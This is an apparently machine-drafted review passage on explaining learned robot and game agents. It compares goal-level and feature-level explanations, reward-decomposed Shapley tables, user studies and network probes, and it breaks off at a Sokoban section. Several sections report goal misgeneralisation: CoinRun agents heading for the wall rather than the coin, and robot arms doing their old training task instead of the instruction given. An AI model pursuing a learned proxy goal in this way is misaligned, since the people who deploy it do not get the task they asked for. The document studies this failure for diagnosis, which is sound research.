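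Marr, who studied vision, reached a similar position on how to understand the brain. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), he distinguishes four levels at which one can describe a system that processes information: the nature of the computation, the algorithm that carries it out, the mechanisms the algorithm uses, and the hardware. One of his examples is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies. A digital computer and a set-up of lasers and photographic plates perform this same computation with different algorithms.

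By the same reasoning, two robots could share a goal-level explanation and have different feature-level ones. For example, a robot with a camera and a robot with distance sensors could both turn south to avoid the crate. Marr called the levels "nearly independent", but he also expected descriptions at different levels to be consistent, as the theory of heat has to be consistent with the motion of particles.

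A goal-level explanation belongs at Marr's top level. A feature-level explanation gives evidence about the algorithm without describing it. Marr made a similar complaint about the neuroscience of his day, which he thought described the behaviour of cells without explaining it. He also thought that the problem a system has to solve determines the top-level description. This assumption is risky for a robot that learns its behaviour, because it may learn to solve a different problem from the one its designer intended, as the *CoinRun* agents did.

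### Reasons and causal histories

According to Malle, Knobe and Nelson's psychology paper *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, ordinary people explain most intentional actions by *reasons*, the beliefs and desires on which someone based their decision to act. For example, they might say that a woman goes running because she wants to get in better shape and believes that running will do it.

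Sometimes people instead cite the *causal history of reasons*, meaning whatever led the person acting to have those reasons. If Kim didn't vote, "she thought that none of the candidates was trustworthy" gives a reason, while "she is lazy" gives a causal history. Kim need not have thought, "I'm lazy, so I shouldn't vote." People can offer both kinds of explanation for the same action, so the two don't compete. For unintentional behaviour, such as being nervous about a test, people just cite causes.

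A reason explanation assumes two things that a causal history does not. The first is that the person was aware of the reason. It makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room, and then add that she didn't know he had helped. The second is that the action was rational, given the person's beliefs and desires.

It is tempting to equate goal-level explanations with reasons and feature-level explanations with causal histories. But beliefs are reasons too, and a feature can enter an explanation as part of a belief. The storeroom robot's movements could get any of these explanations:

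| Explanation | Type, in Malle and colleagues' terms |
|---|---|
| "It wants to get to the west shelf." | Reason (desire) |
| "It thinks the crate is in the way." | Reason (belief) |
| "The crate is in the way." | Reason (the same belief, without the verb "thinks") |
| "It lost points beside crates in training." | Causal history |
| "Its left wheel slipped." | Cause of an unintended movement |

Malle and colleagues point out that leaving out a verb like "thinks" changes the wording of a reason but not the hypothesis behind it. "The crate is in the way" sounds like a fact about the room, but it explains the turn only if the robot detected the crate. A dirty sensor would instead belong to the causal history, and could explain why the robot registered a crate that wasn't there.

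De Graaf and Malle applied this theory to robots. Thellman and de Graaf summarise the proposal in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*. People readily explain robots with the same concepts they use for humans, so a robot should explain its intentional actions by beliefs and desires and its accidents by mere causes. Under this proposal, a sensor ranking isn't a reason until someone translates "the left distance reading is 0.4" into a statement about the crate. This can be difficult because robots perceive the world differently from people. Thellman and de Graaf call this the perceptual belief problem.

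People seem to expect this translated kind of explanation. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) sorted the explanations people expected from robots into categories that included beliefs, desires and perceptions. One of the perceptions was "The robot noticed the fuel tank was low". Anyone who knows that robots need fuel can guess from this what the robot will do next, even though it names neither a sensor nor a goal.

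### Belief as the link

A feature matters because it changes what the robot takes to be true, and that matters because of a goal. Malle and colleagues set out the logic behind a reason explanation in three lines, which for the turn south would be:

1. The robot wants to reach the west shelf without losing points beside the crate.
2. It takes the crate to be next to the direct route.
3. Therefore it goes round by the south.

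The first line concerns the reward function and the second concerns the distance reading, and the robot turns only because of both. Without a penalty for being beside the crate, the robot would drive straight past it. If the penalty remained but the sensor missed the crate, the robot would set off west and lose five points.

The robot drives past the crate in both cases, once because it is indifferent to the crate and once because it hasn't detected it. Moving the crate a little would make no difference either time. Feeding the network a false reading of a nearby obstacle would distinguish the two cases, since only the robot with the penalty would turn. This is a practical consequence of Dennett's general observation that one can't ascribe beliefs without assuming something about desires, or desires without assuming something about beliefs.

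"Belief" here is shorthand for whatever in the robot changes with its sensor readings and guides its actions accordingly. One can use the word without settling whether a robot really has beliefs. In Dennett's view, the predictions are the same whether one speaks of a machine's beliefs or of its stored information. According to Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, few empirical studies of human-robot interaction have set out to investigate whether people think robots' minds exist.

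Naming a feature doesn't identify the belief behind it. A short distance on the left could mean that a crate is close, or that the robot has reached the west wall. Two sensors may also support the same belief, and the same scene can support different beliefs. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, imagines a self-driving car that is about to change lanes when another car starts to merge. The self-driving car brakes hard and stops. If it had expected the other car to give way, it could have kept its speed. Its destination and camera images could have been identical in both cases, so neither would explain the difference.

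People may also attribute beliefs to a robot that it has no way of forming. In an online experiment by Thellman and de Graaf, 155 people watched a video in which a person tried to deceive Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under one cup to under another while the robot was looking away. Nineteen percent of the viewers attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots act mainly on beliefs about physical things and have no working theory of other minds. If so, no analysis of the robot's inputs would have supported these viewers' explanation.

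### Perception, goals and outcomes in one chain

Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for broad-XAI*, combine perception, goals and outcomes in a single causal framework. They adapted it from Böhm and Pfister's model of the causes that people cite when they explain someone's behaviour. Its main chain has five steps:

1. *Perception* is what the robot detects, including anything it infers from its raw readings.
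2. *Disposition* is a temporary internal condition, such as having crossed a safety threshold.
3. The *goal* is whatever the robot is currently pursuing.
4. The *action* is what it does in pursuit of that goal.
5. The *outcome* is the resulting change in the robot or its surroundings.

Two other causes can affect this chain. *Expectations*, such as laws or social norms, shape the robot's disposition. *Events* outside its control, such as a slipping wheel, can change the outcome no matter what the robot was trying to do.

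Suppose the storeroom robot can recharge itself. It reads a battery level of 15%, which is below its safety threshold, so it switches its goal from the shelf to the charger, turns round, and reaches the shelf ten minutes late. An explanation doesn't have to include every step. Someone waiting at the shelf might need only "its battery was low" and can infer the rest. A feature-level explanation covers the battery reading and a goal-level explanation covers the change of goal, so we don't have to choose between them.

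Most learned agents have only one goal, which the designer sets in advance. For these agents, Dazeley and colleagues leave out dispositions, goals, expectations and events, and link perception directly to action. They argue that people often already know the goal, and that explaining the choice of goal is almost meaningless when there was only one. In their view, such an agent has learned a habit rather than a goal, unless it has a model of the world.

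This would mean that most of the explaining has to be done at the feature level. However, it assumes that people are right about what the agent is pursuing, and the designers of a *CoinRun* agent could easily have been wrong. A single reward function can also have several components that favour different actions. Dazeley and colleagues accept that goal-level explanations become useful in this case, because an agent balancing several objectives could explain that it chose a safer action over the fastest one.

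The full chain doesn't fit the turn south very well either. In it, perception affects actions only through the robot's disposition and goal, but the crate didn't change the storeroom robot's goals. The robot still had the same prize to win and the same penalties to avoid, but a different route now served those goals best. Malle and colleagues' three lines describe this better, because they treat the belief and the desire as separate inputs and the action follows from both. The framework is also a proposal rather than a working system. In 2023, its authors knew of no reinforcement learning system that explained its own dispositions, expectations or responses to unplanned events.

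### One table for features and rewards

If a feature's effect depends on the goal, it makes sense to measure that effect separately for each reward component. Shapley values can do this and still add up to the totals. For one action a in one situation s, let φ_ic be the Shapley value of feature i for the component value Q_c(s, a). These values form a table with features as rows and reward components as columns.

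Adding up a row gives the ordinary Shapley value of that feature for the whole Q-value:

Σ_c φ_ic = φ_i

This works because a Shapley value is an average of changes in the output. If the output is a sum of components, each change in it is the sum of the changes in the components, so the Shapley value for the output is the sum of the Shapley values for the components. This property, called linearity, holds even if the robot's network is nonlinear.

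Adding up a column gives the value of that reward component, measured from a baseline:

Σ_i φ_ic = Q_c(s, a) − b_c

The baseline b_c is the component's average value for the same action when none of the features are known. For going south in the storeroom, the crate component was 0. If crate penalties for going south average −1.5 points across all situations, the crate column adds up to 0 − (−1.5) = +1.5. So a column total shows whether the present situation is better or worse than usual for that component, while a bar chart of Q_c shows the component's value.

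The totals are exact under three conditions:

- The components have to add up to the Q-value in every situation that goes into the averages. This is automatic if the robot calculates its Q-value by adding them. A separate network trained on the total reward would only match approximately.
- Every component needs the same treatment of unknown features, with the same situations and the same weights. Separate random samples, or separate networks that estimate the Shapley values, introduce small errors.
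- The output has to be the Q-value of one fixed action, or the difference between the Q-values of two fixed actions. The probability of turning south is not a sum of one probability per reward. Nor does the value of the best action split up in this way if one chooses the best action separately for each component.

A difference of Q-values helps explain a choice. Subtracting the table for west from the table for south shows which features favoured south and through which rewards. The column totals of the resulting table are the reward differences Δ_c, again measured from a baseline.

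A table of absolute differences wouldn't add up like this. Suppose hiding the left distance reading raises one component by 3 and lowers another by 3. The total Q-value doesn't change, so the feature's overall saliency is 0, but the entries in its row add up to 6. Squaring the changes, as Greydanus and colleagues do, causes the same problem. Keeping the plus and minus signs would make the rows add up, but not the columns, because hiding features one at a time can count an effect twice or miss it.

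### Two tables with the same totals

The entries in the table contain information that the totals do not. Consider two robots, A and B, with just two features and two reward components each. Both are deciding whether to drive forward. Robot A's table looks like this:

| Robot A | Avoiding collisions | Reaching the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle distance | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Target position | 0 | 4 | 4 |
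| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

And this is robot B's:

| Robot B | Avoiding collisions | Reaching the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle distance | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Target position | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

For either robot, a feature-level explanation would give the two features equal weight, and a goal-level explanation would give the two rewards equal weight. Only the full table shows that robot B's estimate of collisions depends partly on where the target is.

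Two simple sets of component values produce these tables. The obstacle is either close or out of the way, the target is either near or far, and all four combinations are equally common. The robots' values for driving forward are:

| Obstacle | Target | A: collisions | A: target | B: collisions | B: target | Q-value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the way | Near | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
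| Out of the way | Far | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Close | Near | −8 | 8 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Close | Far | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 | −8 |

The top row shows the decision above, where the obstacle is out of the way and the target is near. Both robots have a baseline of −4 for collisions and 4 for the target, which gives the column totals of 4.

The two robots have the same Q-value in all four situations. If this is also true of their other actions, they will always behave alike, and an ordinary ranking of features will never distinguish them. The fault could still cause trouble if the designer later doubles the collision component, without retraining, to make collisions count twice as much. With a clear path and a distant target, robot A's Q-value for driving forward would stay at 0, but robot B's would fall to −4, so robot B may no longer drive down an empty corridor.

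An entry like robot B's is a fault only if the robot would pass the obstacles in the same way wherever the target was. The collision component includes future collisions, and the target affects where the robot will drive. If the target stands behind a row of crates, its position should therefore lower the collision value.

The way features are hidden can also produce such an entry. Suppose the obstacle is out of the way whenever the target is near, and close whenever the target is far. Beechey and colleagues' method averages over the situations that match the known features, so knowing that the target is near implies that the path is clear. Knowing either feature alone then raises robot A's expected collision value from −4 to 0, and knowing the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 2. The same happens in the target column, and robot A ends up with robot B's table, even though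 its collision estimate does not use the target's position. Filling in the missing features independently, as SHAP does, would restore robot A's own table, but it requires running the robot's network on combinations of features that never occur.

An engineer who finds an entry like this can check it by keeping the obstacle out of the way and moving the target from near to far. Robot A's collision value will stay at 0, while robot B's will drop to −4.

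## Can one kind replace the other?

Neither kind of explanation can fully replace the other. In one experiment, people who saw which parts of a game screen influenced an agent did no better than chance at identifying its goal. Conversely, robots with clear written instructions have failed because someone moved the camera or dimmed the lights, and the instructions don't explain those failures. For some narrower jobs, such as tuning a reward function, one kind may be enough.

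### Guessing the goal from an explanation

An engineer may suspect that the storeroom robot is heading for the wall and not the shelf. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people make this sort of distinction. They used Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four agents, each with its own reward function:

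- *Eat dots*: 1 point for each dot.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts*: 1 point for each pill and each blue ghost.
- *Survive*: half a point for every time step alive.
- *Lose a life*: minus half a point for every time step alive, so the agent did best by dying quickly.

Each of the 100 participants answered 16 questions. For each question, they received an explanation of one agent's decision in a single scene and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

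| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | A video of what the agent did from a similar scene during training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards | A description and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

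The saliency map came last, at 22.5%. With about 400 answers for each type of explanation, that is too close to 25% to show that the maps were worse than no help. But the mistakes had a pattern, in that the most common answer for every goal was wrong. For example, people mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunted pills and ghosts, and the agent that was trying to die for the dot-eating one.

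Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks may disagree about which features matter for a given goal. Another likely reason is that a map of influence doesn't show why a feature influences the agent. A nearby ghost matters to an agent whether it is trying to eat the ghost, escape it or get caught by it, so the map could be bright around the ghost in all three cases.

The chart of expected rewards is a goal-level explanation, but it didn't make the goal obvious either. People recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, average accuracy was only about 30%. To tell those apart, people had to work out from the size and timing of the rewards whether they came from dots, ghosts or staying alive. Labels on the chart would have made this easy, but they would also have revealed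 the answer.

Accuracy was above chance for all four goals only with the video, ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. The video is hard to classify as either kind of explanation because it shows the agent's behaviour and leaves the viewer to infer the goal. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on saliency maps than for goal-level explanations.

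Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, but their ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their answers about saliency maps, but only 23.9% of those were right. With the next-action sentences, very confident answers were right only 20.8% of the time, less often than neutral ones. With the video, accuracy did rise with confidence, from 31.2% for unconfident answers to 60.3% for very confident ones, excluding five answers at the lowest confidence level.

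People rated the video and the next-action sentence almost equally for how well each had helped them understand the goal, with averages of 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5, but their accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. A robotics team that chose explanations by asking users which ones they understood could easily pick one that doesn't work.

The experiment used a game rather than a working robot. Participants judged single scenes, whereas a person in a storeroom would watch the robot for much longer. Each agent was trained separately and had one simple goal, while a robot may have to balance several goals in one policy. Some participants said the survey or the explanations confused them, so clearer instructions might have raised the scores.

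### Marking objects as good or bad

A saliency map can be more informative if it shows the direction of an influence. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made maps of this kind for Ms. Pacman. Their method paints over one object at a time with the background colour and calculates how the Q-value changes:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

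An object with a positive w raises the reward expected from the action, as a dot might, and one with a negative w lowers it, as a ghost might. The map shades each object according to its w.

Forty people took two tests. In the matching test, they watched a five-second clip of the game and judged whether a set of maps came from that clip or another. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second. The maps evidently contained some usable information, but the test only required people to recognise a scene, which is much easier than understanding a decision.

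In the prediction test, all participants watched a clip that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw maps and the other half saw ordinary screenshots. The map group predicted the next move correctly 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. However, the maps didn't show the walls or make clear what each object was, so the map group did about as well with less information about the scene.

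In one scene, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. Most people with screenshots (75%) predicted that it would go for the cherry, as a human player might. Most people with maps (60%) predicted that it would continue down, which it did. The screenshots had led people to assume a sensible goal, and the maps helped to correct that assumption.

This is one scene out of ten, and in another the screenshots led to significantly better predictions. Still, it suggests that features are most useful when an agent's priorities differ from what people expect. Participants predicted the agent's next move, not its overall goal, so the result doesn't conflict with what Towers and colleagues found.

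### Subgoals compared with rules

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, compared a goal-level explanation with a feature-level one more directly. They trained two agents on a small version of Pacman. One, called EAT, had to eat all the food. The other, HUNT, had to eat the pill and then the ghost, and got no reward for food.

Their goal-level explanation consists of *strategic states*, which are situations that work as subgoals. The method finds them in three steps:

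1. Calculate the most likely path between every pair of situations when the agent follows its policy.
2. Group situations that likely paths connect, favouring groups with many routes out.
3. In each group, pick the situations that lie on the most paths out of it, while keeping the picks far apart.

In a simulated building with four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states were the doors. Pacman has too many situations to group them all, so the method covers only those within eight moves of the current one.

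The feature-level explanation came from VIPER, which represents a policy as a decision tree. The tree's rules link the positions of Pacman, the ghost and the pill to an action. Luss and colleagues drew these positions on game boards so people would not have to read the rules as text.

Participants saw ten explanations of each type and answered "hunt", "eat" or "unclear" for each one. The researchers received 37 responses and removed five that looked like duplicates. Participants identified the agent's objective statistically significantly more often from strategic states than from rules (p = 0.01). They also found the strategic states much easier to interpret, answering "unclear" for fewer than 5% of them, compared with more than 25% of the rules.

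The study was small, and the researchers were testing their own method. There were only two objectives to choose from, and they are quite easy to tell apart. The strategic states came as pictures of the board, which showed how much food was gone. Like the video in the experiment by Towers and colleagues, these pictures may have worked because they showed the results of the agent's behaviour.

### Expected rewards for engineers

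Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024) argue in *CrystalBox* that even engineers, who can cope with more technical explanations than these participants could, learn more from expected future rewards than from features. The learned controllers in their study run computer systems, not robots. One chooses the picture quality for the next few seconds of an online video. Its reward has three components: a bonus for high quality, a penalty for changing quality, and a penalty for stalling, when the video stops to load.

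This controller chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another, although the two had very similar recent histories. To find out why, the researchers first applied LIME, a popular tool that fits a simple linear model around one decision to find its most influential features. The top features were recent transmission times, the sizes of recent pieces of video, and the amount of video already loaded. They were the same for both quality levels in both situations, so they didn't explain the choice.

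The expected rewards explained the difference between the two situations. In the first situation, high quality would probably have caused more stalling. In the second, stalling was unlikely, so the controller could take the bonus for high quality.

CrystalBox calculates these figures without changing the controller, whereas the reward decomposition of Juozapaitis and colleagues has to be part of training. It runs the controller on recorded network conditions and adds up the later rewards of each type. A separate neural network learns to predict these totals from the situation and the action. Some runs begin with an exploratory action, so the neural network can also learn what follows actions the controller doesn't usually take.

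Patel and colleagues tested the predictions on recordings kept out of training, both for video and for a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. For every reward component, the predictions were more accurate than those of two methods that estimated the future by sampling from old recordings. They also worked as early warnings. For video, they detected long stalls with few false alarms, while the sampling methods missed every long stall.

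The predictions also helped with choosing the reward function. One version of the video controller, with a weight of 100 on stalling, kept lowering the quality when conditions seemed good. The predictions showed that avoiding stalling was the main reason for most of these decisions. At weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the quality less often, and stalling was less often the main reason.

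This shows that expected rewards are useful, but there is little evidence that they are better than features. The comparison rests mainly on one example with one feature-level tool, and there was no user study. The tool, LIME, explained each action separately. Analysing the difference between the two actions, as in the last section, might have worked better.

Expected rewards also don't show why the controller expected a stall. If a faulty monitor had reported slow transmission, the explanation would still be "to avoid stalling", and an engineer would have to look at the features to find the fault. Patel and colleagues suggest using feature-based techniques to make reward predictors easier to interpret, which would combine the two kinds of explanation.

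The method may also be harder to apply to robots. Computer systems like these give informative rewards at every step, but a robot that is rewarded only when it finishes its task gives the predictor much less to learn from.

### Learning the wrong goal

A goal-level explanation makes a feature-level one unnecessary only if the robot learned the stated goal. The *CoinRun* agents instead learned to follow a cue that coincided with the coin in training, an error known as *goal misgeneralisation*.

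*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that was rewarded during training for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a simulated maze. The line appeared in a different place each time. The experimenters then put the agent in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to get there.

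"Its goal is to reach the yellow line" correctly described the reward and fitted everything the agent did in training. But we can't tell from this description whether the agent would follow the colour or the shape, because it never had to choose between them in training. To describe the learned goal properly, we have to say which features the agent uses to recognise it, so a goal-level explanation can depend on feature-level evidence.

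The same paper shows how such evidence can expose a wrong goal. The *CoinRun* agents had one output that chose actions and another that estimated the value of the current situation. Across 950 images, the value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the visibility of a coin made no discernible difference. A saliency map of the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

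The researchers then made the end wall passable. The agent went straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall, which suggested it would stop there. It had learned to assign high value to the wall but to choose actions that moved it right. An explanation based on the value estimate would have named a goal that the agent wasn't pursuing. This is a risk for any robot whose actions and value estimates come from separate parts of its network.

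Success rates can hide the problem too. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end later collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected them in 55.50%, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence that it had even partly learned the goal. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

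In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to learn to collect it anywhere. But a designer can vary a misleading cue on purpose only after realising that the robot might use it.

### Robots that do the wrong task

These agents all played simulated games, but physical robots can make the same kind of mistake. Robot foundation models are large networks that learn from demonstrations of many tasks. Most of those discussed here are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Since the instruction states the goal in plain words, further explanation may seem unnecessary.

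Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested this with a real robot arm. They further trained a foundation model called π0 on demonstrations that always showed one object from camera position A and another from camera position B. When the researchers asked for the second object with the camera in position A, the arm tended to go for the first one. Its success rate on these new combinations of object and camera position was 0.2.

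The researchers next added demonstrations of a third object from both camera positions. The success rate rose to 0.75, and the arm no longer did the wrong task. So the camera position had determined which object the arm went for, although it was irrelevant to the intended task.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in simulation. It tested several models in familiar scenes with new but feasible instructions. Given these instructions, a newer model, π0.5, completed the new task 13.2% of the time and did the old training task instead 60.9% of the time. On its training tasks, it succeeded in 96.9% of attempts with an instruction and 51.7% without one.

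In one set of scenes, Fang and colleagues removed the object that belonged to the old task. The average success rate of three models on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%, evidently because the familiar object had been attracting the arm.

When Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the instruction "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", models tended to keep picking up the soup. Explaining this behaviour by repeating the new instruction would be wrong. "It's still going for the soup" is a better goal-level explanation and predicts what the arm will do, but to fix the problem, an engineer has to know what triggers the old task.

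The words of an instruction are input features too, and a robot may respond to only some of them. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) describes a navigation model instructed to pass by a stove. The model located the stove correctly but turned towards it. The word "stove" influenced the decision more than "passing by" did.

Fang and colleagues used the influence of the instruction to improve the models' behaviour. Their method calculates an action with the instruction and another without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

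a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

When ω is greater than 1, the instruction has more influence than usual. The best version of the method raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%, so most attempts still failed.

### Finding what caused a failure

A robot can also fail while attempting the right task. In the simulated tests by Fei and colleagues, moving the camera cut the success rate of one model, OpenVLA, from 76.5% to 1.1%. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera moved but only to 92.4% when the background changed. Moving the camera changes where everything appears in the image, so it isn't a purely superficial change, but the task and the instruction stay the same.

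Some newer models are less affected by superficial changes. The success rate of the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell by less than two percentage points under changes in lighting, background or image noise, but by 78.8 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moved.

People can't reliably guess which changes will matter to a particular robot. *StageCraft* (2026) reports that unrelated objects on the table lowered the success of two models on real robots, and that removing the objects restored it to near normal. In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) found that the Octo model did much worse in an industrial simulation even though the task and images had changed very little.

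Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, estimate the effect of each visual disturbance on a particular attempt. For disturbance k, they want to know

Δ_k = risk of failure now − risk of failure with k removed

Repeating the attempt many times with and without each disturbance would measure its effect, but that is slow and might damage the robot. The method instead trains a network to predict the risk of failure from the camera image and the instruction. The network represents the scene separately from the disturbances and gives each type of disturbance its own block of numbers. To estimate the effect of removing fog, the method sets the fog block to zero and predicts the risk again.

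The researchers demonstrated the method on a real arm with the instruction "put the cube in the bowl". During one attempt, they added an unrelated object, then blur, then fog, and finally replaced the blur and fog with near-darkness. According to the estimates, removing the object would have helped little, while removing the fog or restoring the light would have helped a lot. Once they restored the light, the predicted risk fell and the arm completed the task.

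That is a single demonstration, but the researchers also compared the estimates with actual failure rates in simulation. When OpenVLA faced several disturbances at once, the average error was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three general-purpose vision-language models given the same images had errors between 0.24 and 0.31. The method has to learn each type of disturbance from labelled examples, so it can't identify a cause that those examples don't cover.

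For several pairs of disturbances, the estimated benefit to OpenVLA of removing both was much larger than the sum of the benefits of removing each alone. An engineer who considered each disturbance separately could conclude that neither was worth fixing.

The arm's goal was the same throughout the demonstration on the real robot, so no description of that goal could have shown that the fog mattered and the extra object didn't.

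### When one kind may be enough

A goal-level explanation may be enough when a robot works in familiar conditions and people, such as the bystander in the storeroom, want to know what it will do next. Expected rewards may also be enough for an engineer adjusting the balance between speed and safety, as long as the sensors work properly.

A feature-level explanation may be enough when everyone agrees on what the robot is trying to do and only the cause of a failure is in doubt. If an arm keeps missing the bowl because the room is dark, someone can turn on the light without knowing the Q-value of any movement.

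Before moving a robot to a new place, engineers need both kinds of explanation. They have to propose a goal, look for features that always coincided with it in training, and then separate the two. For the storeroom robot, that means moving the shelf away from the wall. A saliency map that is bright around the shelf wouldn't show that the shelf is the goal, because the robot might be using it only to find the wall. Engineers also need both kinds before changing the reward weights without retraining, since two robots with the same feature totals and the same reward totals can respond differently to the change.

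Accident investigators also need both kinds of explanation. If the storeroom robot hits the crate, it may have failed to detect it, which would require work on the sensors or the network that interprets them, or the penalty may have been too small, which would require a change to the reward function. An investigator given both explanations may still not understand them, so Anderson and colleagues tested the combination on people.

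## Can a robot's goal be read from inside its network?

Some networks contain parts of a goal that researchers can read, such as the position of a target or the object a robot arm is about to pick up. In several experiments, changing one of these internal factors also changed what the agent did. None of these factors is a complete goal, though, and it is often hard to be sure what a factor represents.

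If a goal is an internal factor, a feature-level method could produce a goal-level explanation. An engineer could then look inside the network, without moving any furniture, to find out whether the storeroom robot was heading for the shelf or the wall.

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the robot from its network's activations. For the storeroom robot, it could work like this:

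1. Let the robot make many trips and record the activations at every step.
2. Label each step with the fact, such as whether the robot goes to the west shelf next.
3. Train the classifier to predict the label from the activations.
4. Test it on new trips.

Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A high score means "yes". Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it can't compute much by itself. The weights also define a direction in the activations, and researchers can change the activations along it.

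An *intervention* changes the activations while the robot is acting. Researchers can add the probe's direction, so that h becomes h + αw, where α sets the strength, or replace h with activations recorded in a different situation. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the researchers check whether the robot's behaviour changes as the label predicts. They also try random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance might send a robot off course.

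A successful intervention is evidence that the network uses the information. A successful probe is evidence only that the information is present, and a network can carry information that has little effect on its actions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports an example in vision-language-action models. A probe could identify the type of instruction a model had received with over 99% accuracy, yet the instruction often made little difference to what the model did. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

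The label may also coincide with something simpler. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained probes on OpenVLA as it controlled a simulated arm. One of their labels was the arm's subgoal, such as whether it should be moving towards the bowl or the plate. Probes on most of the 33 layers were over 90% accurate. But the arm always picked up one of two black bowls and put it on the plate, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge made the predictions easier. A probe that detected only whether the gripper was holding something could probably have done well. They also recorded only successful runs, so the subgoal the arm was pursuing never differed from the one it should have been pursuing.

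Lu and colleagues did not try to change the arm's behaviour. The same caution applies to *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025), which used probes to recover how the scene changes from one step to the next.

A goal in the full sense would have to pass more than these two tests. Changing it should change the robot's target, and the robot should keep pursuing the new target when it starts from a different place or its path is blocked.

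### A target in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside an agent with a known case of goal misgeneralisation. The agent had learned to reach a piece of cheese in simulated mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers could predict which it would do 82.4% of the time from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork where the two routes parted. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

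The network had 128 grids of activations about halfway through, each laid out like a map of the maze. The researchers looked at them and found 11 that were active around the cheese. They then replaced these 11 grids with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

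Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value could also redirect the agent. It often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese was more effective than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also have tracked its position.

These 11 grids pass both tests, but they represent where the cheese is, not whether the agent is after it. When the researchers put in activations for cheese far from the corner, the agent could ignore it, as it did real cheese there. In the terms used earlier for the storeroom robot, this makes the factor more like a belief than a desire. An explanation based only on these grids might give the cheese as the agent's goal while the agent was heading for the corner.

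Mini and colleagues also looked for something closer to a desire. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this difference from the agent's activations, the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference did not make it more likely to. In many cases, the subtraction had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which again suggests a belief.

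### A plan for pushing boxes

A bystander learns more from an agent's intended route than from the position of one possible target. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for such routes in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The agent had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure.

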